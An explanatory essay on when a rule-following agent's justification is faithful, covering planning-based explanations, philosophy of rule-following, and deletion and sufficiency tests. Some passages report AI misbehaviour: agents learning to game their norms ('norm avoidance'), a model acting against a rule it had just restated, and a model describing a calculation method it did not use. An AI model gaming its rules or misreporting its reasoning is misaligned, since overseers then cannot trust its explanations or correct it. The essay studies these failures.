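# Whether the rules an agent cites are the rules that produced its decision

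## Rule-following agents and what makes a justification faithful

Some artificial agents, whether robots or programs that choose their own actions, have to follow norms, which are rules of behaviour such as "pay before you leave the shop". When someone asks such an agent why it acted as it did, it may justify its action by citing a norm, for example "I did not take the watch because that would have been stealing". The justification is faithful if the norm influenced the decision in the way the agent says it did. Researchers disagree about how to ensure faithfulness and how to check for it, and some doubt that a justification needs to be faithful.

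Much of this work uses the same small example. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), a robot goes to a shop that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The user wants both, and the robot has a rule to bring out everything the user wants, but it can afford only one. It could walk out with unpaid goods, but a stronger rule forbids that, so it buys the glasses and leaves. When the user asks why it did not leave with everything, it replies that it could have, "but that would have broken more important rules".

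Whether that reply is true depends on what went on in the robot before it reached the door.

### How the robot plans

Planning researchers usually model an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. The model has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. In the shop, a state specifies what the robot is holding, what it has bought, what it can afford and whether it has left. The robot's actions are picking up, putting down, buying and leaving. Each of these actions has only one possible outcome, so a plan is just a sequence of actions.

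The robot's rules concern the whole trip and not a single moment, which is why its designers write them in linear temporal logic. This is ordinary logic ("and", "or", "not") with operators for time. **G** means "always", now and at every later step. **F** means "eventually", now or at some later step. There are also operators for "in the next step" and "until". For each item *o* in the shop, the two rules are:

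**G** ¬(leave ∧ holding(*o*) ∧ ¬bought(*o*))

**F** (leave ∧ holding(*o*))

The robot never leaves holding *o* without having bought it, and at some point it leaves holding *o*.

Neither formula contains the word "stealing". *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on norm-following agents, distinguishes two kinds of norm that explain where the word comes from. Regulative norms oblige, permit or forbid. Constitutive norms define what counts as what. For example, taking an item from a shop without paying counts as stealing it, unless the person is the manager. A robot that says "that would have been stealing" relies on a norm of each kind, and it could be wrong about either.

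The robot has money for only one item, so it cannot satisfy both rules for both items and needs a way to compare failures. Kasenberg and colleagues use a violation cost, which here is the number of items for which the robot breaks a rule.

| Plan | Items taken unpaid | Wanted items left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |
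| Pick up both, buy one, leave | 1 | 0 |
| Pick up both, buy neither, leave | 2 | 0 |

Each rule also has a weight and a priority. The planner trades off rules of equal priority by multiplying each violation cost by the rule's weight and minimising the sum. A higher-priority rule always takes precedence over lower-priority ones, however many of those the agent must break. The rule against theft has the higher priority, so the planner compares the first column before the second. The first column eliminates the two thefts and the second eliminates leaving with nothing, which leaves the two honest purchases tied.

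The priority matters because, if both rules had equal priority and weight, buying one item and stealing the other would carry a penalty of 1, the same as an honest purchase, and the robot would have no reason not to steal.

A policy specifies an action for every state. Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, compute a policy by value iteration, which repeatedly scores each state by the states reachable from it until the scores settle. Checking rules about time requires memory, so their planner adds a record to each state of whether the agent has already satisfied or broken each rule.

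Many agents start from a reward instead, a number that the agent receives after each action. In reinforcement learning the agent finds, by trial and error, a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. The value of an action *a* in a state *s* is the total reward to expect from taking it and acting well afterwards:

Q(*s*, *a*) = E[*R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …]

Here *R*₀ is the reward for the action itself, *R*₁ the reward one step later, and so on; E stands for the expected value, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A common method, Q-learning, starts from a guess. After each step, which brings a reward *R* and a new state *s*′, it corrects the guess by a fraction α of the error:

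Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α[*R* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

where the maximum runs over the actions *a*′ available in *s*′. The finished policy picks the action with the highest value.

Suppose "buy" ends up with a value of 7.3. That number combines the penalty for theft, the bonus for bringing the glasses and the discount for delay, so anyone looking for reasons cannot tell from it which of them decided the choice.

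### Conforming to a rule and following it

A passage by Immanuel Kant, reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Do Your Duty*, describes a shopkeeper who does not overcharge an inexperienced customer. Duty requires this, but the shopkeeper does it out of self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains that Kant found such actions lacking because they conform to duty only by accident, and the agent would not have done what duty required if it had conflicted with self-interest.

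We can use the distinction without crediting robots with a good will. A second robot could have no rule against theft but have learned to leave with paid goods only, because in training it lost reward whenever it set off the door alarm. It would buy the glasses and leave the watch, making exactly the same moves as the first robot. If someone switched off the alarm and the robot learned that it was off, it would take both without paying.

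Yamada (2010) points out in *Rule Following* that any action conforms to infinitely many rules, because every condition that happens to be true yields another rule of the form "do this if that condition holds". If the robot went shopping on a Tuesday, its purchase conformed to "buy the glasses if it is Tuesday". Only some of these rules help produce the action, so a justification that shows only that the action conformed to a rule gives almost no evidence that the rule produced it.

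Observing an agent for longer helps, but it can't establish which rule the agent follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the best-known version of this problem, from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has only added numbers below 57. Their past sums fit addition and "quaddition" equally well, where quaddition is a function that agrees with addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Asked for 68 + 57, an adder should say 125 and a quadder 5. Kripke's sceptic argues further that no fact determines which function the person meant, and that writing the rule down would not help, since a written rule can be misread too.

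The question is narrower for the shopping robot because an engineer can open the program and see which formula the planner evaluated, whatever philosophers may say about the formula's meaning. The difficulty remains for an agent known only through its behaviour, since there is no formula to look up.

### Faithful and plausible

A related distinction applies to the agent's later explanation of its decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the process behind the output, and an explanation can have either without the other. Their example is a text generator that learns from explanations people have written and then supplies explanations for another model's decisions. Its output will sound like a human explanation whatever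 the other model did. In the worst case they describe, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the convincing explanation that comes with it for the model's real grounds.

The robot could say, "I bought the glasses because you need them more than the watch." This answer is plausible but false, since no rule ranks the two items. The true answer, that the watch would have done just as well, sounds worse.

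Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already understood how the model decided would not need the explanation. Kasenberg and colleagues showed 89 people dialogues with the shopping robot and asked them to rate whether they understood the robot, whether they understood how it makes decisions, and whether they trusted it to obey norms in a principled way. The full explanations scored higher than two cruder versions on the first two questions, and clearly higher than one of them on trust. These ratings measure plausibility and are not evidence for or against faithfulness. The case for faithfulness rests on how the program computes its answers.

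Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, name four conditions for the reasons that language models write out to be fully faithful. Each stated step should matter to the conclusion. The conclusion should depend on the stated steps and not on something else. The account should leave out no critical cause. The reasoning should also be sound, though they hold this condition more loosely, because a model may reason badly and report that reasoning correctly. A reason that cites a rule can easily be incomplete. The robot's reply about "more important rules" is true, but it omits that the robot would have bought both items if it had had enough money.

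Jacovi and Goldberg expect that explanations will rarely, if ever, be strictly faithful, and they would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs. They also warn that the claim that a system is "inherently interpretable" should be verified rather than taken on trust.

### Three kinds of agent

The shopping robot plans directly from weighted rules. Its justifications can be faithful by construction, meaning the program computes them from the same rules, weights and model of the world used to select the action. It does this by comparing the actual trip with the best alternative. The approach requires someone to write the rules and an agent that knows exactly how its world works. The method for answering "why" questions also requires a world without chance. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of rules, among other things, so Kasenberg and colleagues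 expect the approach to scale poorly to large problems.

Other agents combine explicit rules with components learned from data. Alcaraz calls them hybrids and builds on one by Emery Neufeld. In Neufeld's design, the rules define what counts as a violation, and the agent learns how to respond. As the agent moves between states, a checker compares each state's labels with the written norms and reports any violations. The agent learns separate values for expected reward and expected violations, and it puts avoiding violations first when it chooses an action. Alcaraz adds a panel of advisers, representing parties such as the user or the police, that argue over whether a norm applies in the current situation.

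A hybrid agent can cite a written norm, but it chooses actions using a learned estimate of future violations, and that estimate can be wrong. The agent may avoid a harmless action because training taught it to expect violations that wouldn't occur. Alcaraz also found that such agents can learn to game their norms, which the thesis calls norm avoidance. In the shop example, a robot might do this by getting itself appointed manager.

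Language models belong to neither group. They write their reasons as text, often in a chain of thought produced before the answer, and have no list of weighted rules that an engineer can consult. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play poker and write down, at each turn, their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the share of the pot that a player must put in to stay in the hand), the decision rule and the decision. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It restated the rule, which was to fold if the chance was below the odds, raise if it exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. The chance exceeded the odds by about 0.25, so the rule required a raise, but the model wrote "call".

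Wang separates two questions that the word "faithful" can blur: whether the decision follows from the cited rule, and whether the action follows the decision. In that hand, the decision did not follow from the rule, but this was visible only because the numbers were written out. If the model had written 0.20 for its chance of winning, "call" would have followed from the rule, whatever had produced that decision.

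Sometimes the text contains no such hint. Barez and colleagues recount a finding by Lindsey and colleagues about how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size alongside a calculation. When asked for its method, it described the schoolbook one, adding digit by digit and carrying, and didn't mention the lookup. The explanation was plausible, and the sum conformed to the rule it cited. This is post-hoc rule citation, in which a model names a rule after the decision, through a process separate from the one that made the decision.

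### Norms learned from behaviour

The shopping robot's designers gave it its rules, but agents can also infer norms by watching others. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, search for temporal-logic formulas that describe an agent's observed behaviour, scoring the candidates by violation cost. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents assign a probability to each possible norm and revise it as they see what others do. These norms are of the same two kinds as the robot's: prohibitions that hold at all times ("Don't empty the apple orchard") and obligations to bring something about ("Pay the cleaner in the next 30 steps").

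The quaddition problem arises in practice for both methods. A finite record of behaviour fits more than one norm, so the agent may settle on the wrong one.

Current language models often fail to work out a community's norms from observation. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a model in a simulated community, such as a café, with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm. A red cross marks anyone who breaks it. After 200 steps of watching and acting, the model has to complete new tasks without a violation. The best model, Claude Opus 5, managed this in 55.3% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so it failed mostly because it hadn't found the norm. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that nobody may move within six squares of someone from another social group. It kept to this rule from step 40 to step 96, while other agents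 made 173 such moves without penalty, and gave it up only after it received a penalty itself.

Suppose someone had asked the model at step 80 why it was keeping its distance. "Because the norm here forbids coming closer" could have been a faithful answer, even though the community has no such norm. An answer is faithful if it correctly reports which norm led to the decision, even when the agent is mistaken about the norm. It also shows an observer which norm to correct.

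### Three views of what a justification must do

People who accept all these distinctions can still disagree about what standard the robot's justification should meet when it cites its rule against theft. On one view, represented by the work on the shopping robot, an agent should compute its justification from the same objective its planner used, with the same rules, weights and priorities. On a second, causal view, a cited rule explains an action only if the agent, deciding again without that rule, would have done something else. On a third view, the cited norms need only support the action given the facts, however the agent chose it.

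## The view that justifications should come from the planner's own objective

Designers of expert systems, programs that give advice by applying stored specialist knowledge, had to decide where justifications should come from long before anyone built the shopping robot, because their users wanted reasons for the advice. In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) held that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning, and that a program can ensure this only by generating the text from the same knowledge it uses to solve problems. A programmer can easily write reasons in advance, but they become outdated as the program changes.

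One of their systems gives advice on Lisp programs. It recommends replacing the command SETQ with SETF because SETQ can assign a value only to a simple variable, while SETF can assign one to many kinds of storage location. Its knowledge base contains many differences between the two commands, and it cites this one because it bears on the goal of the advice, which is to make the program easier to maintain.

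The shopping robot applies the same principle to norms, and it finds its reasons by running its planner again.

### The case against a separate explainer

Developers of machine-learning systems often leave an opaque model in place, fit a simpler model to its outputs, and present the simpler model as an explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such explanations "must be wrong", because a simpler model that fully reproduced the opaque one could replace it. Fidelity, the usual measure of the gap between the two models, is the share of cases in which they give the same output. At 90% fidelity, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the people who receive the explanations cannot tell which ones are wrong.

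A stand-in can also match a program's outputs but give the wrong grounds for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too, even after accounting for age and criminal record. But because age and criminal record both correlate with race in the data, a stand-in that uses race can reproduce the predictions of a program that doesn't. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS is such a program, and suggests calling stand-ins "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

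The same thing could happen in the shop if an observer modeled the norm-following robot with the rule "never carry unpaid goods past a working door alarm". As long as the alarm worked, the model would predict every trip correctly and so have 100% fidelity, even though the rule isn't the robot's actual reason for what it does.

This point about grounds supports Rudin's case better than the claim that explanations must be wrong. An explanation can leave out much without being false. The robot's reply about "more important rules" is true, even though it doesn't reproduce the planner and couldn't replace it. Rudin's argument from replacement applies to explanations that are models meant to replace the original on all its inputs.

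Some philosophers of science defend explaining an opaque system with a stand-in model, even one that computes differently. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that scientists learn about the world from idealised models that misrepresent it, and that a stand-in can likewise give real understanding of a system without perfect fidelity. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also points out that science has not usually required its models to be strictly true, and tries to separate legitimate idealisation from deceptive explanation. Both may well be right about understanding how a system tends to behave. But someone who cites a rule makes a narrower claim, that this rule ruled out that alternative on this occasion. A model that reaches its outputs on other grounds can't establish that claim.

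Rudin's alternative is to use models that people can read, which "provide their own explanations". Rudin argues that with structured data and meaningful variables, such models often lose little or no accuracy, although many developers assume otherwise. For example, three rules that use only age and the number of past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but adds that some interpretability can be built in even there. Fleisher notes that many developers see a similar advantage for deep learning in translation and game playing.

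For an agent that plans, readable rules are only part of what Rudin asks for. Anyone can read the robot's two rules, but the robot chose its trip by searching through many states, and the rules alone don't show what it weighed against what in that search. The 2020 algorithm by Kasenberg and colleagues provides that information.

### From rules to a plan

In their 2019 paper, Kasenberg and colleagues write the robot's rules in what they call violation enumeration language, which adds objects and counting to linear temporal logic. Each rule begins with ⟨*o*⟩, which marks *o* as a "costly" variable and makes the planner count violations separately for each item. The two items for sale are the glasses and the watch, so the planner treats each rule as two copies of equal weight and priority, one for each item.

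It then turns each copy into a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them based on what is true in the world. The machine for "leave holding the watch" needs two states, "not yet" and "done". The machine for "never leave with the watch unpaid" needs "clean" and "broken", and it can never go from "broken" back to "clean".

Machines this simple are enough because a finite stretch of behaviour can show that each of these rules has been satisfied or broken. A good prefix is an opening stretch after which the rule is satisfied whatever happens next, and a bad prefix is one after which it is broken regardless. Logicians call a rule co-safe if every behaviour that satisfies it has a good prefix, and safe if every behaviour that breaks it has a bad one. The goal of bringing the watch is co-safe and the ban on theft is safe. The algorithm accepts only these two classes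 of rule, which excludes "return to the charging point again and again, for ever", because no finite stretch can show whether that rule is satisfied or broken.

The planner works in the product of the world and the machines. A state in the product lists the state of the shop, *s*, and the current state of every machine:

(*s*, *q*₁, *q*₂, *q*₃, *q*₄)

Kasenberg and colleagues then score each rule: 1 for a co-safe rule that the robot has satisfied, −1 for a safe rule that it has broken, and 0 otherwise. The scores together form a satisfaction vector, Sat, and the reward for a step from one product state to the next is the change in that vector:

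*R* = Sat(next state) − Sat(present state)

When the planner adds up these rewards over a trip, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the final vector minus the initial one. The robot can't affect the initial vector, so the trip with the best total reward, which value iteration can find, is also the trip that ends with the robot's rules best satisfied.

"Best" needs a definition, because vectors have no natural order. To compare two trips, the planner subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies each difference by the rule's weight, and adds up the results separately for each priority. The highest priority with a nonzero total determines which trip is better. A designer could do without priorities by giving the ban on theft a weight greater than all the lesser rules together, but would then have to know in advance how many objects the shop sells.

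### Answering a "why" question

A user may ask "why *P*?" for any *P* that the safe and co-safe formulas can express, including facts about the whole trip, such as "you never bought anything".

1. It checks that *P* was true of the trip. If *P* was false, the robot corrects the user. Asked "Why didn't you buy anything?", it answers "I bought the glasses."
2. It checks whether *P* could have been false. For this it sets all the robot's own rules aside and plans for not-*P* alone. If no plan achieves not-*P*, the robot says so. Asked why it didn't buy everything, it answers that this was impossible.
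3. If not-*P* was possible, it restores the robot's rules, adds not-*P* with a priority above all of them, and plans again. The result is the best trip, by the robot's own rules, on which *P* is false.
4. It compares that trip with the actual one and returns the rules that each of them breaks.

At step 2 the algorithm doesn't check what stood in the way, so the robot doesn't mention that it was short of money. The main argument for this view rests on step 3. That step uses the same rules, weights, priorities, model of the shop and planner that produced the trip, and adds only the user's question, so there is no second model that could give a different answer.

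The table gives violation costs, item by item, for the actual trip and for the alternatives that two different questions lead to.

| Trip | Glasses taken unpaid | Watch taken unpaid | Glasses left behind | Watch left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the glasses (actual trip) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Buys the watch, takes the glasses unpaid | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys the watch only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

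When the user asks why the robot did not leave with everything, not-*P* is "leave holding both items". The robot can afford only one, so the lowest-cost way to leave with both includes one theft. At the higher priority, the actual trip has a cost of 0 and the alternative a cost of 1. This difference decides the comparison, so the planner does not consider the missing watch. The robot's reply about more important rules is based on this comparison. If the user asks how leaving with everything would have been worse, the robot names the two violations and says that leaving with unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch.

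In this dialogue the robot describes an alternative in which it buys the watch and steals the glasses. It could have described one in which it buys the glasses, as it really did, and steals the watch. The algorithm scores the two alternatives equally and has no rule for choosing the one closer to what happened.

The algorithm also returns evidence for each violation, so that someone who understands the rule but did not watch the trip can verify that the trip broke it. Evidence is a set of facts, each tied to a moment, such as "at step 2, not holding the watch". Minimal evidence that a trip τ breaks a rule φ is the smallest set *E* that meets two conditions:

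τ ⊨ *E*, and every trip τ′ with τ′ ⊨ *E* breaks φ

where τ ⊨ *E* means that all the facts in *E* are true of τ. For the theft of the glasses, three facts are enough, all from the moment at which the robot is outside: it has left, it is holding the glasses, and it has not bought them. Evidence that the robot never left with the watch is longer, because it needs a fact for every moment of the trip. Several sets may tie for the smallest, in which case any of them will do. The robot's spoken answers leave these facts out, though it keeps them in memory and could produce them for a user who wanted proof.

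### A choice that no rule explains

The last row of the table covers the question "Why did you buy the glasses?" Not-*P* is "never buy the glasses", and the best such trip is to buy the watch and leave. Like the actual trip, it involves no theft and leaves one item behind, so the difference is zero at both priorities. The robot answers that it "could have avoided buying the glasses" and that this "would not have broken more important rules".

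No rule explains why the robot bought the glasses and not the watch, and it doesn't make one up. Something in the program other than a norm determined the choice, perhaps the order in which it lists the actions. A system that had to give a reason for every choice would get this one wrong.

A recent method for explaining another kind of agent, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, shows how easily this can happen. Designers lay out the ways such an agent can reach a goal as a tree, and the agent chooses among them. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the tree to answer questions of the form "why this and not that?" In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A plain "why?" produces six factors, while "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?" produces two, that the agent's own card was available and that it preferred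 to use it. The method infers the preference from the choice: if an option was open and the agent passed it over, the agent valued it less. Designers can add explicit values to the tree, but without them the method would report a tie as a preference, and in the shop it would answer that the robot preferred the glasses.

A formal proof can also miss the tie between a justification and the planner's objective. In *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012) translate a plan into logical formulas and construct each explanation as a proof from them, so the explanation is correct if the planner is. Their example is a phone assistant that sends someone a photo. The plan includes opening the album because that puts the phone in album mode, which is required for selecting a picture. Selecting a picture is required for pressing "send by e-mail", which is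 part of sending the picture, and sending the picture is part of the user's task. Each link is a fact about the plan, and a single rule of inference joins them.

Such proofs are easy to find. Seegebarth and colleagues gave their program two seconds to explain each step of a 47-step plan, a count that includes the larger tasks the planner broke down into smaller ones. The program found between 1 and 8,147 explanations per step, with an average of 961, and it found every possible explanation for 37 of the 47 steps. All these explanations are correct, so a user needs some other basis for choosing which one to read.

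They prove that a step is "necessary" in the sense that this plan would fail without it, though a different plan might not need it. In the shop example, the method would show that buying the glasses was necessary for leaving with the glasses paid for. This is true, but it leaves out that the watch would have served equally well. Replanning reveals the tie because it covers plans other than the one the robot chose.

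### What the comparison guarantees

Suppose the actual trip is at least as good, by the robot's rules, as any other trip, and replanning has produced the best trip on which *P* is false. If the actual trip is strictly better than that one, it is strictly better than every trip on which *P* is false, so the robot's answer holds for all of them even though the robot names only one.

This is a guarantee about the objective. The robot may not have compared these two trips while it was in the shop, and the answer doesn't record the order in which value iteration processed the states. Defenders of this view can reply that the order doesn't matter. An optimal planner chooses a trip because no other trip ranks above it, and the comparison shows which rules gave it that rank.

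The justification depends on the two suppositions, so both runs of the planner have to be optimal. If the first run fell short, the alternative might turn out better than what the robot did. The 2019 paper by Kasenberg and colleagues leaves this case out because it assumes the agent behaves optimally, and the robot has no sentence to describe it. Other researchers treat it as a useful result. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) also turns a user's "why" question into a restriction on the planning problem, and a restriction can lead to a better plan than the planner's first proposal.

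If the second run misses the best alternative, the robot may cite a rule that a better alternative would have respected. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a hospital scheduler where this can happen. The scheduler assigns nurses to shifts under twenty policies and adds a penalty for each violation: 3 points for ignoring a nurse's preference, and 5 points plus the shortfall for an understaffed shift. To explain an assignment, the program forbids it, solves the problem again and reports the penalties. When asked why a nurse, Zelda, had a certain Saturday off, it finds that any other schedule would violate her preference for Saturdays.

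Explaining why another nurse, Howard, did not have the day shift on 8 February is harder, because the solver has to consider every other nurse's preferences. It doesn't finish within five seconds, so the program stops it and treats the latest schedule as the best one. In that schedule a nurse called Yanni loses her preferred shift. The program reports that with Howard on the day shift "all possible schedules would violate policies", and adds a note that other schedules may violate different ones. But the solver has not shown that every such schedule violates a policy. The note doesn't mention that one might exist that breaks none, in which case no policy kept Howard off the day shift.

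Planners can prove that they have found the optimum instead of asking users to assume it. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, have a planner issue a certificate along with its plan. An ordinary checker confirms that the plan works and calculates its cost, *B*. A separate verifier then checks a proof that no plan costs less. The proof uses a property of pairs, each consisting of a state and the cost of reaching it. The property has to meet three conditions:

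- it holds for the starting state at cost zero;
- every action preserves it;
- no goal state with a cost below *B* has it.

Together these imply that no sequence of actions reaches the goal at a total cost below *B*. Dold and colleagues adapted A*, a standard search algorithm, to write such proofs with modest overhead, though they describe certifying optimal plans as still in its infancy. Their planner minimises a single total cost, so the shop's two priorities would have to be combined into one scale, with a theft counting for more than all the missing items together. A justification would also need two certificates, one for the actual trip and one for the alternative.

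A certificate of this kind can be wrong about the world if the model behind it is wrong, and the guarantee for the robot's answers has the same limit. If the shop had a discount for two items and the robot's model did not include it, the robot would say that buying everything was impossible. That answer would correctly report why the robot never considered buying everything, but it would be false because the discount made it possible.

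The planner can handle chance by maximising expected satisfaction, but the explanation algorithm needs a deterministic world. The algorithm compares the actual trip with one alternative, and when chance plays a part, a single plan can lead to many different trips. Kasenberg and colleagues leave open what the robot should say when it planned well but broke a rule through bad luck.

Finally, the list of rules has to be complete. Their planner accepts further objectives at the lowest priority, such as a small penalty for every step, which makes the robot prefer short trips. But the explanation lists only violations of the temporal-logic rules. If a user asks such a robot why it didn't pick up the watch and put it back before leaving, the algorithm reports a tie, because the longer trip breaks no additional rule. This answer is true but omits the actual reason, which is the penalty for extra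 steps.

Learned rewards, neural policies and approximate planners make all of these assumptions less likely to hold. Even where they do hold, the comparison can't show that the rules are the ones the robot's owner wanted.

### From the comparison to a sentence

The guarantee covers the result of the comparison, but not the robot's translation of it into English. When asked for its rules, the robot says that it must leave the store "while holding everything". The planner's rule is more lenient. It minimises the number of items left behind, so leaving with one of two is better than leaving with none. Kasenberg and colleagues translate costly variables as "every" because wording closer to the count would have made the sentences needlessly complex. Seegebarth and colleagues accept a similar loss when they suggest skipping steps of a proof that a user wouldn't need. They acknowledge that this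 technically destroys the proof's correctness.

The 89 people who rated the robot's dialogues all saw versions that used the same explanation algorithm, so their ratings did not test faithfulness. Kasenberg and colleagues warn against reading the ratings as support for the algorithm. Merhout and Inclezan asked 12 people whether their program's explanations made sense, and most said yes, even about the doubtful explanation involving Howard. Winikoff tested whether explanations helped people and found no clear benefit, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none.

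### The price in computing time

Computing time grows exponentially with the number of rules because the planner works on the product of the world and the machines. In a shop with ten items, the robot has twenty copies of its rules, each with its own machine. With two states each, the machines can combine in up to 2²⁰ ways, about a million, for every arrangement of the shop. In the slides for their 2020 talk, Kasenberg and colleagues called the planner "impractical for nontrivial domains". A "why" question adds one more machine, for not-*P*, so the robot may take longer to justify a trip than to plan it.

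## The view that a cited rule explains an action only if the action depended on it

An agent can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. A driver approaching a turn who knows that drivers ought to signal has a reason to raise an arm, but may raise it only to wave to a friend. In a 1963 argument about human action, the philosopher Donald Davidson held that a person acts because of a reason only if the reason causes the action. Philosophers who denied this could describe how a reason makes an action look sensible, but Davidson thought they could not explain what it means to act because of that reason.

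Davidson added that people can be wrong about their own reasons. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner may sincerely name the kinder motive when the other one led to the act.

On the causal view, citing a rule to explain an action is correct only if the action depended on the rule. A robot that cites its rule against theft can therefore be wrong even if it contains the rule and its action complied with it, because something else may have determined what it did. The source of the citation doesn't matter. Even a bystander's guess is correct if the action depended on the rule, although a lucky guess gives no reason to trust the next one.

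Courts use a similar idea in cases about liability for harm. Under the but-for test, an act caused an injury if the injury would not have occurred without the act. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in such cases.

The shopping robot's own method keeps all its rules and forces a different trip. A but-for test instead removes a rule and lets the robot choose any trip. The two methods agree for this robot. Without its rule against theft, it would leave with both items, because nothing else in its objective counts against taking them without paying.

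### Which rule does the agent have?

To remove a rule, one must first know which rule the agent has, and Kripke's quaddition example showed that past behaviour doesn't settle that. Wittgenstein had raised the same problem in his remarks on rule-following. A common reply appeals to dispositions, meaning what someone would do in situations that may never arise. An adder and a quadder would answer 68 + 57 differently, even if no one ever asks them. Likewise, the robot with a rule against theft and the robot that learned to avoid the door alarm have different dispositions, even if the alarm never fails.

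The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rule-following describes three objections to this reply. One is that people's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too large for any human to add, so a sceptic can redefine quaddition to differ from addition only for those. Simon Blackburn answered that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though no glass will ever survive the journey, and that people might have extended dispositions of this kind too. Paul Boghossian objected that a glass on Alpha Centauri would still be an ordinary glass, but a person who could add such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe, and that what such a creature would do is not a fact about the actual person.

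Another objection is that if dispositions determine the rule, some mistakes count as correct answers. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19, and on this view they are correctly following a strange rule. The remaining objection is that a rule determines what someone ought to do, while a disposition is a fact about what they will do.

The objection about error also applies to robots. Suppose a robot's camera misses small objects, so it sometimes leaves a shop with a pencil it hasn't paid for. Its dispositions perfectly fit the rule "never take unpaid goods larger than a pencil". But if its planner contains a formula against all theft, the robot has the broader rule and sometimes breaks it by mistake. If the planner contains no written formula, the robot can be described either way.

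Testers can still make progress by ruling out plausible rivals and ignoring bizarre ones. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wenshuo Wang (2026) considers language models that explain people's choices. If a model attributes a choice to a rule, Wang wants researchers to name that rule and examine cases where it and its nearest alternatives lead to different choices. Without such cases, a system that predicted choices well and then added a persuasive story would look just as successful as one that explained them. In the shop, a trip with the alarm off would distinguish the two robots.

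### Deletion and sufficiency

A deletion test removes the cited rule and has the agent decide again. If the action changes, the rule was necessary for it. A sufficiency test keeps the cited rule and whatever counted against the action, removes everything else that supported the action, and checks whether the agent still takes the same action.

To see how these tests can disagree, consider a robot that adds all its concerns into one score. It loses 5 points per theft and 1 point per wanted item left behind, and it adds a learned term *L*, fitted to its user's past reactions:

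score = −5 × (thefts) − 1 × (missing items) + *L*

Under Plan A, the robot acts honestly and leaves one item behind, while under Plan B it brings both items but steals one. The table shows the scores for three versions of the robot. In the weak-rule version, the penalty for a theft is only 0.5.

| Robot | Learned term | Full score | Theft rule deleted | Other support for A removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
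| Single restraint | A 0, B 2 | A −1, B −3 | A −1, B 2 | A −1, B −3 |
| Double restraint | A 3, B 0 | A 2, B −5 | A 2, B 0 | A −1, B −5 |
| Weak rule | A 3, B 0 | A 2, B −0.5 | A 2, B 0 | A −1, B −0.5 |

All three robots choose plan A, and all three could say, "I did not choose B because that would have been stealing."

The single-restraint robot's learned term favours theft. Without the rule, theft (B) beats A by 2 to −1, so the rule was necessary for the robot to choose A. It was also sufficient, because nothing else supported A. The robot's citation of the rule is therefore true on any version of the causal view.

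The rule was not necessary for the double-restraint robot to choose A, because its learned term also favours the honest plan. The rule was still sufficient, since A scores −1 against −5 without the learned term.

The weak-rule robot's citation is false, because deleting the rule would not change what the robot does. Only the learned term keeps the robot from stealing, since its rules penalize one theft less than one missing item.

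The sufficiency test has to keep the rule about missing items. If a tester removed that rule too, the weak-rule robot would score A at 0 and B at −0.5 and choose A. Any rule that counted against theft, however slightly, would pass such a test.

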